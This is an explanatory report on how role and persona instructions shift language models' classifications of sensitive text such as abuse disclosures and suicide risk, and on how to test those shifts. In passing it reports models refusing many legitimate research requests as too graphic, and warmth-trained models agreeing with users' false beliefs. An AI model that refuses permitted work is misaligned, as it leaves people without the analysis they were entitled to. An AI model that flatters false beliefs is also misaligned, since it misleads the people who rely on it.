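# How persona and role instructions change language models' judgements of sensitive content

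## Role instructions and the judgement of sensitive content

A role instruction is text in a prompt that tells a language model who it is or how to approach its task, such as "You are a content moderator" or "Answer as an emotionally intelligent assistant". The persona is the character, profession, temperament or demographic profile that the instruction describes. Developers often put a role instruction before a classification task, in which the model reads a text and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "hate speech" or "needs escalation". Sensitive content is text about abuse, sexual violence, self-harm, hatred, trauma or similar matters, where a wrong label can hurt someone. For example, a message from a person in danger may go unread, or a filter may mistake a survivor's account of an assault for pornography and remove it from a forum.

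The role usually sits in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's text and applies to the whole exchange. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes an order of authority in which the system prompt ranks above anything the user types. The developer or the company deploying the model usually writes the system prompt and can change it quickly. For example, xAI deleted a line about politically incorrect claims from a system prompt of its chatbot Grok on 9 July 2025 and added a similar one three days later.

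Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends giving the model a role in the system prompt to focus its "behavior and tone", and says that even a single sentence makes a difference. An older Anthropic guide claimed further benefits, including better accuracy in complex work such as legal analysis. Neither guide shows whether a role makes a model better at judging a message about abuse.

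### The parts of a classification prompt

Here is a short invented prompt in full.

> You are a trauma-informed counsellor.
>
> Decide whether the message below describes abuse by a current or former partner.
>
> Answer "yes" if the writer reports violence, threats, or control over money, movement or contact with other people. Otherwise answer "no".
>
> Message: "He checks my phone every night. He says it's because he worries about me."
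>
> Answer with one word, yes or no.

The first line of the prompt gives the role, the second sets the task, the third defines the labels, the fourth supplies the text, and the last fixes the output format. Deleting only the first line gives the baseline, which is the same task with no role instruction. The layout also stays the same, because *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing capitals or spacing, can alter a model's output.

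Prompts vary in how they divide material between the system and user messages. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, put only the persona in the system prompt, and the text and the question in the user's message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a model the company trained specifically for safety classification, puts all instructions and definitions in the system message and only the text to be classified in the user's message.

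A baseline prompt may also come with a role already in place. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that a company building on a commercial model adds its instructions to others that it often cannot see. The model developer's own instructions may already cast the model as a helpful assistant. A test against a baseline therefore measures the effect of adding a role to whatever instructions are already there.

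The output format may ask for a justification as well as a label. A justification is whatever the model offers as its reasons, whether highlighted words, a written explanation or step-by-step reasoning. A rationale is narrower: the words in the text that an annotator or a model marks as the grounds for a label. (OpenAI's guide uses "rationale" for a sentence or two of explanation, which is a justification in this report's terms.) Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, asked models for both. The models had to reason step by step in character, then return a label and a list of the words that support it. The baseline prompts kept the same structure but left out the persona.

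### What the tasks ask for

Researchers on personas have studied hate speech detection more closely than any other task. Yuan and Yang both use HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive language or normal. Most of the difficulty is in distinguishing hate speech from offensive language, since a post can be vulgar and insulting without attacking anyone as a member of a group.

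Suicide risk needs finer labels. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a set of posts annotated by clinicians, separates active suicidal thoughts, roughly those that involve acting, from passive ones, such as a wish not to wake up. It also separates ongoing risk from past risk. One post can carry several labels, for example when the writer describes a past attempt and then a present wish to be dead.

Studies of partner abuse often give the model a simpler task. In *Digital Voices of Survival* (2025), a model outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether a post is a person's own disclosure of domestic violence, as a first step towards matching victims with support. The invented prompt above sets the same kind of task.

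Emotional safety is the most loosely defined of these notions, and one study of it shows how much a prompt has to specify. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite posts from public mental-health datasets, producing three versions of each. The "safe" version was hopeful, and the "borderline" version expressed distress or despair, often in metaphor, with no explicit harm. The "unsafe" version contained a concrete element from one of six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, or criminal planning. The researchers then asked four models from Meta's Llama 3 family to classify the rewritten posts, once by the three safety levels and once by the six categories of harm.

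The classification prompt they print contains no role. It states the task, lists the categories and specifies the format. On the three-level task, where guessing would be right a third of the time, the three smaller models scored between 49% and 51% and the largest scored 66%. Adding three labelled examples per class was enough to raise all four to between 78% and 87%, a gain of 21 to 32 points. People who add a role often rewrite the rest of the prompt at the same time, so an improvement credited to the role may come from those other changes.

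The six categories also overlap. The instructions to GPT-3.5 use a person holding a gun to their own head as an example of the weapons category, while the labelled examples for the classifiers use a person reaching for a gun in desperation as an example of suicide and self-harm. Without labelled examples, the largest model classified every suicide text correctly but under half of the weapons texts. Mislabelling weapons texts as suicide would produce this pattern, but the published accuracies do not show which wrong labels the model chose. When a text fits two definitions, something else in the prompt has to determine the label, and a role could be what does so.

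Labels like these are used for several kinds of decision. OpenAI's guide lists filters, review queues for human moderators, and systems that rank a post lower in a feed. Researchers use the labels to annotate datasets too large for people to read. Chatbot developers use them on their own traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. When cases are this rare, a system that catches most of them will also flag many harmless conversations, and OpenAI accepts some of these false alarms in order to detect real cases. OpenAI added in later work on the same problem that the signs may be spread over many messages, none of which would be labelled on its own.

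People disagree about these labels too. Yuan and colleagues had 293 people judge the same twenty posts, of which the original annotators had marked ten as hate speech and ten as merely offensive. They then grouped the respondents into the sixteen Myers–Briggs personality types. Respondents of one type labelled 67.5% of the posts as hate speech on average, while three types averaged below 50%. This is weak evidence about personality. The researchers acknowledge that Myers–Briggs has limited scientific validity, the respondents came from a university mailing list, and each type had only about eighteen people on average. The results are better evidence that a question as short as "Is this text hate speech?" leaves a lot to interpretation. Annotators' beliefs, backgrounds and identities affect how they interpret it, and some posts are ambiguous.

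Training narrows the gap without closing it. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether a model's replies to users in distress were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. (They were rating replies. Agreement on how to label the users' messages might be higher or lower.)

Reference labels are the human labels against which a model's labels are checked. Because annotators disagree, these labels are usually decided by majority vote, and researchers often filter them further. Yang and colleagues dropped posts on which the three annotators had chosen three different labels. Yuan and colleagues kept only the posts in one of their datasets that annotators from all five countries had called hateful. Both choices make the reference labels more reliable, but they also remove some of the contested posts, which are the most likely to change label when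 a role is added to the prompt. Pinzuti and colleagues had no human reference labels. GPT-3.5 wrote each text to fit its label and no person checked the result, so their accuracies measure agreement with GPT-3.5.

### How a role can change a label

A language model produces text one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, given everything that comes before, and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the invented prompt the two words that matter are "yes" and "no". Write d for the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". If no other word is in play, then

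P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and the model answers "yes" when d is above zero, provided it always takes the likelier word. Yuan and colleagues set their models up this way, with the randomness turned off.

A role instruction flips the labels of texts near the boundary first. Suppose the message about the phone has d = 0.4 at baseline. The formula gives a probability of about 60% for "yes", so the label is "yes". Restoring the counsellor line changes the scores because it is part of "everything that comes before". If it lowers d by 0.6, the new difference is −0.2, the probability of "yes" falls to about 45%, and the label flips to "no". For a message that reports a broken wrist, with d = 3, the same reduction lowers the probability only from 95% to 92%, so the label stays "yes".

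This arithmetic does not determine whether a role raises or lowers the score. A counsellor role might raise it, because counsellors learn to recognise surveillance as a form of control, or lower it, because counsellors avoid naming a client's experience before the client does. The model may have learned both associations from its training text, and which one prevails for a given message has to be measured. This can be done quite directly when the scores are available. For one model, Yuan and colleagues found that d was above zero for every post under one persona and scattered around zero under another.

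Many applications draw the answer at random according to the model's probabilities instead of taking the more likely word, so a message with a 60% probability of "yes" gets a "no" four times in ten even when the role stays the same. Many newer models also write out reasoning before they answer, and according to Anthropic's guide, this thinking is always on in several of its latest models. The formula still holds at the moment of the answer, but "everything that comes before" now includes the reasoning. A role can then affect the label both directly and through its influence on the reasoning, which may move d far from the value the prompt alone would have given.

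### Uniform shifts and item-specific changes

A role may shift the model's judgements of all texts in the same direction, or it may change how the model interprets particular texts. The table gives invented values of d for four messages and the resulting labels.

| Message | Baseline | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He broke my wrist last winter." | 3.0, yes | 2.4, yes | 3.0, yes |
| "He checks my phone every night…" | 0.4, yes | −0.2, no | −0.2, no |
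| "She keeps my bank card so I don't overspend." | −0.3, no | −0.9, no | 0.3, yes |
| "We argued about the dishes again." | −2.5, no | −3.1, no | −2.5, no |

Role A lowers the values for all four messages by 0.6. The model has become stricter about the word "abuse" and less ready to answer "yes" to any text, but the differences between the messages stay the same, and so does their order from most to least likely abuse. Anyone with access to the scores can undo the shift by moving the cut-off from 0 to −0.6.

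Role B produces an item-specific change. It lowers d by 0.6 for the phone message, raises it by 0.6 for the bank-card message and leaves the other two unchanged. No cut-off restores the baseline labels, because the two middle messages have swapped order. Half the labels have flipped, but neither the average of d nor the number of "yes" labels (two out of four) shows this, because both are the same as before.

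Most real roles will presumably do some of each. For a text i one can write

d_role(i) = d_baseline(i) + b + e(i)

where b is the average change over all the texts and e(i) is what remains for that text. A large b with small e(i) is close to a uniform shift. Whether the change is an improvement is a separate matter. A uniform shift helps if the baseline was too eager or too reluctant, and an item-specific change helps only if the model now reads the affected texts more as careful people would. But the claim usually made for a counsellor role, that it helps a model understand what a frightened person means, is a claim about e(i). A demonstration that the model now flags more messages is evidence about b.

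### Roles, facts about the user, and rules

A role is easy to confuse with a fact about the user or the writer of a message. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues contrast "You are a concerned mother", which gives the model a role, with "The user is a concerned mother", which describes its audience. A classification prompt may also contain a fact about the message's writer, such as "The writer is fifteen". Such facts can properly change a label, since the same words may call for a different response when they come from a child. "You are a trauma-informed counsellor" gives no information about the message or its writer, so if adding it changes the label, only the model's interpretation of the message has changed.

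The other is a rule that defines the label. If the invented prompt included the sentence "Count checking a partner's phone as control over contact with other people", the phone message would be a "yes" by definition. A colleague can read that sentence and object to it, and an auditor can check whether the model followed it. The counsellor role may lead to the same answer, but then the model has supplied a rule that nobody wrote down.

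OpenAI's guide relies on rules throughout, and its template has no line for a persona. It recommends a four-part policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and short examples of borderline cases. It also advises writers to avoid words like "generally" and to send ambiguous cases to a person. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this approach "policy-as-prompt". They warn that a model may not interpret a rule as intended even when the rule is clear to people, and that the main way to find out is to compare the model's decisions with human ones. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) goes further and argues that written rules are not enough, because moderation depends on context, time and intention and needs room for deliberation and appeal.

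That seems right for the hard cases, and it is why people use roles: no list of rules will cover every way a person can describe being controlled. But when a rule does cover a case, the role should not change the judgement. If the prompt includes the sentence about phones and the counsellor role still changes the label on the phone message to "no", the model has failed to apply a written definition, and a warmer or better-informed persona does not justify the error.

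## Writing the role: what "trauma-informed" and "emotionally intelligent" ask of a model

Developers often hope that a care-oriented role, one centred on concern for the person affected, will handle the messages that written rules miss. Common examples are "trauma-informed", "empathetic" and "emotionally intelligent". "Trauma-informed" and "emotionally intelligent" had established meanings in health care and psychology before developers used them in prompts. Those meanings mostly concern how to treat a person. Neither includes a test for whether a text describes abuse, so a model that has to answer "yes" or "no" must supply its own.

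### Trauma-informed practice

A widely used definition of "trauma-informed" comes from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US federal agency. Its 2014 guidance applies the term to a programme, an organisation or a whole system of services. A trauma-informed organisation realises how common trauma is, recognises its signs in clients and staff, builds that knowledge into its policies, and tries not to re-traumatise people. One of SAMHSA's examples of re-traumatising is physically restraining a patient who has been sexually abused. The guidance lists six principles: safety; trustworthiness and transparency; peer support; collaboration; empowerment and choice; and attention to cultural, historical and gender issues. SAMHSA presents them as principles "rather than a prescribed set of practices or procedures".

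Most of this has no counterpart in a classification task, because a model that outputs one word cannot offer peer support or share a decision with a client. But two elements are relevant to the label. Staff should recognise signs of trauma, and they should take "universal precautions", which means expecting that anyone who comes to the service may have experienced trauma. A model that picked up either idea would probably answer "yes" more readily.

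Universal precautions make sense in a clinic because a receptionist can be gentle with every visitor without working out which of them have been abused, and gentleness does the others no harm. That reasoning does not apply to a classifier, whose purpose is to tell messages apart. If it treated every message as likely abuse, it would also flag ordinary disagreements, such as an argument about the dishes.

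SAMHSA also makes trauma depend on how a person experiences an event, so the same event may be traumatic for one child in a family and not for a sibling. The invented prompt in the previous section defines abuse by what the partner does: violence, threats or control. A model told to be trauma-informed might look instead for harm to the writer, and the writer of the phone message reports none. But the definition can support either answer, because SAMHSA warns that people may not connect the effects they suffer with what happened to them, which would make the lack of reported harm poor evidence against abuse.

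Guidance for people who work with victims has the same gap. C3P's *Trauma-Informed Communication Guidance*, which accompanies an online safety-planning tool, tells staff to convey warmth, validate emotions without escalating fear, and offer choices. It also tells them not to minimise harm or use clinical or legalistic language. These instructions fit together well in a conversation, but in a labelling task a model could treat the warning against minimising as a reason to answer "yes" and the warning against legalistic language as a reason to avoid the word "abuse".

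NOVA's *Trauma-Informed Prompt Guide for Generative AI Tools* gives victim-service organisations ready-made prompts for tasks such as drafting policies and planning training. In these prompts, "trauma-informed" describes the language of the output, which should be free of assumptions and victim-blaming. NOVA tells staff not to ask an AI system to assess a survivor's level of risk or decide whether someone is credible. A developer who adds "trauma-informed" to a prompt for sorting messages by urgency is using the phrase for a task very close to the risk assessment that NOVA rules out.

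### Emotional intelligence

In *Emotional Intelligence*, Salovey and Mayer (1990) defined the term as the ability to monitor one's own and other people's feelings, tell those feelings apart, and use the information to guide thought and action. They divided this ability into appraising and expressing emotion, regulating emotion, and using emotion to solve problems, for example in planning or creative thinking.

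Appraising other people's emotions is a kind of labelling, so this concept looks better suited to a classifier than SAMHSA's. But labels such as "afraid" and "ashamed" describe what the writer feels, while the invented task is about what the writer's partner does. A good emotional reading of the phone message might be that the writer sounds fairly calm, perhaps a little protective of the partner, and a model that stopped there would have a reason to answer "no".

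Salovey and Mayer review a questionnaire that asked psychiatric patients how they would react to a truck coming at them at ninety miles an hour. A typical answer might be "I'd feel terror", but a patient who has trouble putting feelings into words might say only that he would want to get out of the way. A classifier that relied on emotional wording would underrate the second answer, although the danger is the same in both. It could make the same mistake with abuse, which some people describe just as flatly.

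Emotional intelligence is a skill, so telling a model that it is emotionally intelligent can at most lead it to use abilities that its training already produced.

### Four parts of a care-oriented role

"You are a trauma-informed counsellor" implies several instructions. The invented role below makes them explicit for the same task of spotting partner abuse.

> You are a counsellor at a domestic abuse service. You are warm and never judge. Look for signs of fear, isolation and control, even where the writer plays them down. Missing someone in danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

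The sentences give the model, in order, an identity, a tone, things to attend to, and the relative seriousness of a miss and a false alarm. The table shows how they might affect the model's judgement of the phone message, which is also invented: "He checks my phone every night. He says it's because he worries about me."

| Part of the role | What could favour "yes" | What could favour "no" |
|---|---|---|
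| Identity | Most people who write to such a service have been abused | Counsellors let clients find their own word for what happened |
| Tone | Warmth towards the writer may mean taking the checks seriously | Not judging may mean accepting that he worries |
| What to attend to | Nightly checks are a form of control, and "he worries" may be playing it down | The writer mentions neither fear nor isolation |
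| Cost of a miss | The model needs less evidence before it answers "yes" | Nothing |

The identity implies who is likely to be writing. A domestic abuse service mostly hears from people who have been abused, so a model in that role may assume a higher chance of abuse before reading the message. That would be reasonable for messages sent to such a service but a mistake for posts on a general forum.

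Tone instructions should have no effect here, because the prompt allows only one word of output, which leaves no room for warmth or coldness. If deleting "You are warm and never judge" changes the label, an instruction about tone has affected the judgement. A developer who needs only a label can leave such instructions out.

The instruction about what to attend to is the closest of the four to a written rule, and it probably has the most specific effect. It would hardly matter for the message about the broken wrist. In the phone message, it turns "because he worries" from an innocent explanation into a possible sign that the writer is playing something down. An experienced counsellor may well read it that way. The danger is that no explanation can then count as evidence against abuse. A model could also treat "We know each other's passcodes and he looks up recipes on my phone" as playing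 something down.

The effect of the cost sentence can be worked out, on the assumption that the model's probability of "yes" is a fair estimate p of the chance that the message describes abuse. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost F. Answering "no" then costs pM on average, and answering "yes" costs (1 − p)F. "Yes" is the cheaper answer when

p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off for "yes" is a probability of 50%, or d = 0, where d is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". If a miss is four times as bad, the cut-off falls to 20%, or d = −1.39. With the invented baseline scores from the previous section, the phone message (d = 0.4) remains a "yes", the bank-card message (d = −0.3, about 43%) changes from "no" to "yes", and the argument about the dishes (d = −2.5, about 8%) remains a "no". This is a uniform shift because the cut-off moves by the same amount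 for every text.

The word "worse" does not specify how much worse. A model that treated a miss as thirteen times as bad as a false alarm would flag the dishes too. A developer with access to the scores can choose the ratio and move the cut-off directly, which at least gives other people a number to dispute. The right ratio also depends on what happens after a "yes". If the system sends an offer of help to the writer's phone, the partner who checks the phone every night may read the offer first, so even a correct "yes" can do harm.

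A role of two or three words leaves the model to decide which of these parts to fill in, and how. "Trauma-informed" suggests looking for signs of trauma and, through universal precautions, being ready to find them. "Emotionally intelligent" suggests attention to expressed feeling and perhaps a gentle tone, with no hint about consequences. If models pick up these associations, the trauma-informed role should produce more "yes" answers than the emotionally intelligent role to calmly worded messages like the one about the phone. This is a guess based on the definitions, but it is easy to test.

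### Experiments on care-oriented wording

No published study seems to have changed only the words "trauma-informed" or "emotionally intelligent" in an otherwise fixed prompt and counted how many labels changed. Studies of hate speech have compared personas on fixed labels, but the personas were personality types and demographic profiles. All the evidence on care-oriented roles is therefore indirect, some of it much more so than the rest.

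Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Exploring Modular Prompt Design for Emotion and Mental Health Recognition*. They collected 54 prompts from 30 studies of emotion and mental health and found that 22 included a role. They then ran classification tasks with and without a persona, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The mental health persona was an "expert system" with "a highly sensitive and empathetic approach" and a talent for spotting signs of anxiety, depression and stress. Because this persona combines an identity, a tone and things to look for, the results cannot separate the effect of empathy from that of expertise.

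The researchers tested four models on about 200 posts from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct labels without and with the persona on the three mental-health tasks.

| Model | Stress: yes or no | Suicidal or depressed | Severity of suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 67.5 | 70.7 → 71.9 | 29.5 → 33.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1 → 58.5 | 70.5 → 67.5 | 31.2 → 30.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 68.0 → 61.5 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 24.0 → 30.5 |
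| Mistral-7B | 65.3 → 57.0 | 70.4 → 71.7 | 27.0 → 28.0 |

The same persona improved Qwen2's performance on suicide risk and worsened it on stress. Most of the changes are small. With 200 posts, GPT-4o's gain of 4.4 points on suicide risk is about nine posts. Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. If a persona corrects fifteen labels and makes fifteen others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though thirty labels have changed. Mistral's loss of about eight points on stress means that at least about sixteen labels changed, and possibly many more.

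Kim and colleagues also rewrote the task instruction in several styles without any persona, and this part of the study may be more informative about emotional language. The "clear and direct" version told the model to focus on the writer's mental state and emotions. The "emotionally descriptive" version told it to immerse itself in the post, sense the writer's "mental turmoil" and let this insight inform its answer. On the stress task, the emotional version lowered accuracy in all four models, including GPT-4o (from 66.5% to 58.5%) and Qwen2 (from 68% to 52%). The clear version left GPT-4o's accuracy unchanged and lowered Qwen2's only to 63%.

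Qwen2's result looks like an extreme uniform shift. Its macro F1, an average over the labels that drops when a model neglects one of them, fell from 0.66 to 0.38. On an evenly split set of posts, a model that gave every post the same answer would score 50% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.33, so Qwen2 was probably close to doing that. The published figures do not show which answer it gave more often, but an instruction that assumes the writer is in turmoil would plausibly produce too many "yes" answers.

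The emotional version helped the larger models judge the severity of suicide risk. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 42.7%, but it reached 40% with the clear version, so most of the gain came from having a fuller task instruction of any kind. Adding the empathetic expert persona lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by two to four points under every style of instruction. The researchers still recommend the persona for predicting suicide risk, but their GPT-4o results support using it only when the prompt lacks a proper task instruction, which few developers would leave out. They also suggest testing empathetic, neutral and expert tones as separate versions of a persona, which would come much closer to answering the question.

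Identity alone had very small effects in a study of interviews about violence. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) gave two small Llama models interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violent injuries, and asked the models to identify the themes. The system prompt cast the model as an anthropologist, a Black anthropologist or an African American Studies anthropologist. It described the subject as the experiences of either "gun violence survivors" or "Black men as gun violence survivors". Software then compared the models' themes with those found by human researchers.

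Switching between the Black anthropologist and the African American Studies anthropologist changed the share of machine themes that matched a human one by 0.4 percentage points. Mentioning Black men in the context raised the share of human themes that the models found by one point, while how the researchers split the interviews changed it by as much as 32 points on average. All three identities were anthropologists, none was care-oriented, and the task was open-ended, with no fixed list of labels, so these results don't show that roles are unimportant.

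More worryingly, the models refused an average of 44% of the requests in a run, even though the prompts cast them as researchers analysing interviews. They refused most often because they treated the descriptions of violence as too graphic. A classifier built on such a model may therefore refuse instead of answering "yes" or "no", and the messages lost this way are likely to be the most serious ones.

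### Warmth, therapeutic habits and facts about the user

The best evidence on tone comes from models trained to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 exchanges between people and chatbots, had the chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the rewritten exchanges. They then tested both the original and the warm models on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

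The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions, by 7.4 percentage points on average, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap widened to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a false belief that the user stated. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors, not the extra training. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the study has since appeared in *Nature*, with the more cautious claim in its title that such training "can reduce accuracy".

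Training of this kind is a much stronger intervention than a role instruction because it changes the model's parameters and so affects every later conversation, while a role only adds text at the start of one. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran a further test that is more relevant here, in which they put the warmth instructions into the system prompts of two models without this training. Errors increased again, but the increases were smaller and less consistent. When users stated false beliefs, the increase reached 14 points for one model and 12 for the other.

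This result may not apply to classifying the phone message. In the experiment, the belief came from the user, who was talking to the model and might be pleased or upset by the answer. A classifier usually has no conversation with the writer of the message it judges, so a warm model may be less likely to go along with a belief like "because he worries about me" when classifying. The study did not test any task of that kind.

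Care-oriented behaviour has its own failures. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, examined two open models for seventeen traits of therapists, including empathy, premature reassurance (comforting people before understanding the problem) and over-pathologising (treating ordinary distress as illness). For each trait, the researchers had a model write replies with and without it, then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it wrote a new reply pushed the model towards the trait.

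Both models already showed strong empathy without intervention. Premature reassurance was weak by default, but the researchers could amplify it, as they could most of the ten traits that a psychologist had judged undesirable. The psychologist's list also included over-pathologising. In a labelling task, premature reassurance would presumably turn some "yes" answers into "no", and over-pathologising would do the opposite. So the word "empathetic" may add little empathy to a model that already shows it strongly, and nobody has shown that the word leaves related habits unchanged. However, Zeng and colleagues altered the models' internal activity rather than their prompts, and used one of the same two models to score the free-text replies. We don't yet know whether a sentence in a prompt has similar effects on labels.

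Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, did change the prompt, but they varied facts about the user instead of the model's role. They gave fifteen models a standard test of emotional understanding, in which the model reads a short scenario about someone and picks the most likely emotion from a list. Nine human annotators first checked the questions, and the researchers dropped those whose answers might reasonably depend on who was asking. The researchers then added a profile of a socially advantaged or disadvantaged user, unrelated to the person in the scenario, to the system prompt.

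The user profile changed the answers even though it was irrelevant. Accuracy differed significantly from the no-profile baseline in eleven of the fifteen models, and fell in nearly all of those. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 91% with no profile to 80% with an advantaged user and 77% with a disadvantaged one. Fang and colleagues also measured the flip rate, or how often an answer differed from the baseline, which studies of care-oriented roles lack. They found it was higher for disadvantaged profiles. In the written reasoning they examined, most models drew on the profile. A role instruction is a different kind of text, for the reasons given in the previous section, but the study makes it harder to assume that a model will keep background text in the system prompt separate from its reading of someone else's feelings.

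### Whether people agree on what counts as trauma-informed

Testing whether a role makes a model more trauma-informed would still leave uncertainty, because people have to judge the result, and trained people only partly agree about it. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) studied the help available to victims of stalking and other abuse carried out through phones, accounts and trackers. They put 50 questions drawn from victims' Reddit posts to five chatbots, and three coders rated all 250 replies. Two coders had backgrounds in social work and experience of supporting victims, and the third was a computer scientist trained in the same work.

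The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.63 for empathy but only 0.36 for "voice and choice", meaning whether a reply leaves decisions to the victim by offering options. The coders had already refined their definitions together in a pilot round. People would expect both qualities in a trauma-informed response, and empowerment and choice is one of SAMHSA's six principles.

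Alpha was lower still, at 0.27, for whether the advice took account of risks such as provoking the abuser. That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because alpha can be low when most replies receive the same rating, even if the coders nearly always agree. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem, was 0.71. The researchers report no comparable figure for empathy or for voice and choice. Alpha was 0.70 for the more concrete question of whether a reply directed the victim to suitable human or organisational support.

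The coders rated replies, and their agreement might be higher or lower for labels on the victims' own messages. But if people with this training still interpret "voice and choice" differently after discussing its definition, a model given only the word "trauma-informed" has to infer much of what it means.

Two of the five chatbots, HopeChat and Ruth, were built for survivors of domestic violence. HopeChat did worse than the general-purpose models on several measures. Ruth was competitive on some technical measures but weak on trauma-informed support. Across all five systems, almost a fifth of the replies contained advice that could increase the danger or destroy evidence, such as telling someone to block an abuser at once. The two products may differ from the general models in much more than their roles, so Tabassum and colleagues cannot show what a care-oriented role contributed. Their results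 do show that a system presented as support for survivors can give them worse help than a general chatbot.

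## Testing whether a role changes the output

To show the effect of a role, a test has to change only the role. It also has to measure how many labels change when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, because wording also affects language models' output.

### Fixing the task, the format and the model

The tester first writes the task, the label definitions and the output format, and uses them unchanged in every prompt, so that an effect of clearer definitions is not mistaken for an effect of the role.

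The format needs as much care as the definitions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave an early Llama model 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and asked which of two outcomes was better. When they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the dilemmas, nearly all of the model's apparent moral preferences reversed. It now almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, whatever the dilemma. Newer models are probably less sensitive to format, but a tester who used one format for the role and another for the baseline could still mistake a format effect for a role effect.

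The tester should record the sampling settings, any limit on answer length and the dated version of the model, since providers can update a model without changing its name. Alternating between the prompts is safer than finishing one before starting the other, because a change the provider makes during the test then affects both.

### Writing the baseline, the role and their paraphrases

The baseline determines what the test measures. Comparing "You are a trauma-informed counsellor" with a prompt that has no role shows the effect of adding this role. Comparing it with "You are a message reviewer" shows the effect of replacing one role with another, and comparing it with "You are a counsellor" isolates the effect of the words "trauma-informed". A tester with enough resources should run both a prompt with no role and one with a neutral role.

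Each role then needs several control paraphrases, which are rewordings that keep its meaning. Here are three invented wordings of two roles.

| Neutral role | Trauma-informed role |
|---|---|
| You are a message reviewer. | You are a trauma-informed counsellor. |
| Act as a reviewer of messages. | Act as a counsellor who works in a trauma-informed way. |
| Your role is to review messages. | Your role is that of a counsellor with a trauma-informed approach. |

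"You are a caring therapist who notices hidden abuse" would not work as a paraphrase, because it gives the model something new to look for. A colleague who has not seen any results can help by checking that the wordings in each column mean the same thing.

With only one wording per role, the tester cannot separate the role from its wording. Suppose that each wording raises or lowers the share of messages the model escalates by some amount w, apart from what the role means. The test then measures

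observed shift = role effect + (w_role − w_neutral)

Separating the two terms on the right requires testing more wordings of each role. Testing more messages makes the left-hand side more precise but can't separate those terms, because the same two wordings apply to every message. If w varies between wordings with a standard deviation of s, averaging over K wordings of each role leaves an error of about s√(2/K). When s is 3 percentage points, the error is 4.2 percentage points for one wording of each role, 1.9 for five and 1.3 for ten.

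### Choosing texts and repeating runs

A role changes the labels of borderline messages first, so a test that uses only clear cases, such as a broken wrist or an argument about dishes, may find no effect. The test set needs borderline messages, which the tester can find by asking several people to label a sample and seeing where they disagree.

The flip rate depends on the share of borderline messages in the test set. If a role flips 30% of borderline messages and 2% of clear ones, the flip rate is 16% in a test set that is half borderline, but 3.4% in real traffic where one message in twenty is borderline. Reporting separate rates for borderline and clear messages keeps the test set's mix from distorting the result. A random sample of traffic is also useful because it gives an estimate of the flip rate in deployment.

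The tester should choose the messages before seeing any model output. If the test set contains only messages that the baseline labelled "yes", every change must be from "yes" to "no", and the role will appear to make the model less likely to answer "yes".

Repeated runs show how much the labels vary when nothing has changed. If a model has a 60% chance of answering "yes" to a message, two independent runs of the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Reducing the randomness reduces this variation, but models accessed over the internet still vary somewhat even at the lowest setting. Ten runs per message give a usable estimate of the model's chance of answering "yes". If the deployed system will run each message only once, the tester should also report the flip rate for single runs.

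### Counting refusals and malformed answers

A model may refuse to answer, invent a label, or write at length without choosing a label. These responses are outcomes of the test, and a role can change how often they occur.

Doudkin (2025), in *LLMs on Drugs*, gave GPT-5-mini 100 multiple-choice science questions under each of five instructions. One was a sober control, and the others told the model it was under the influence of LSD, cocaine, alcohol or cannabis. The number of answers with no option letter rose from 21 under the control to between 38 and 60 under the drug personas. Doudkin counted these answers as wrong, and accuracy fell from 45% to between 10% and 30%.

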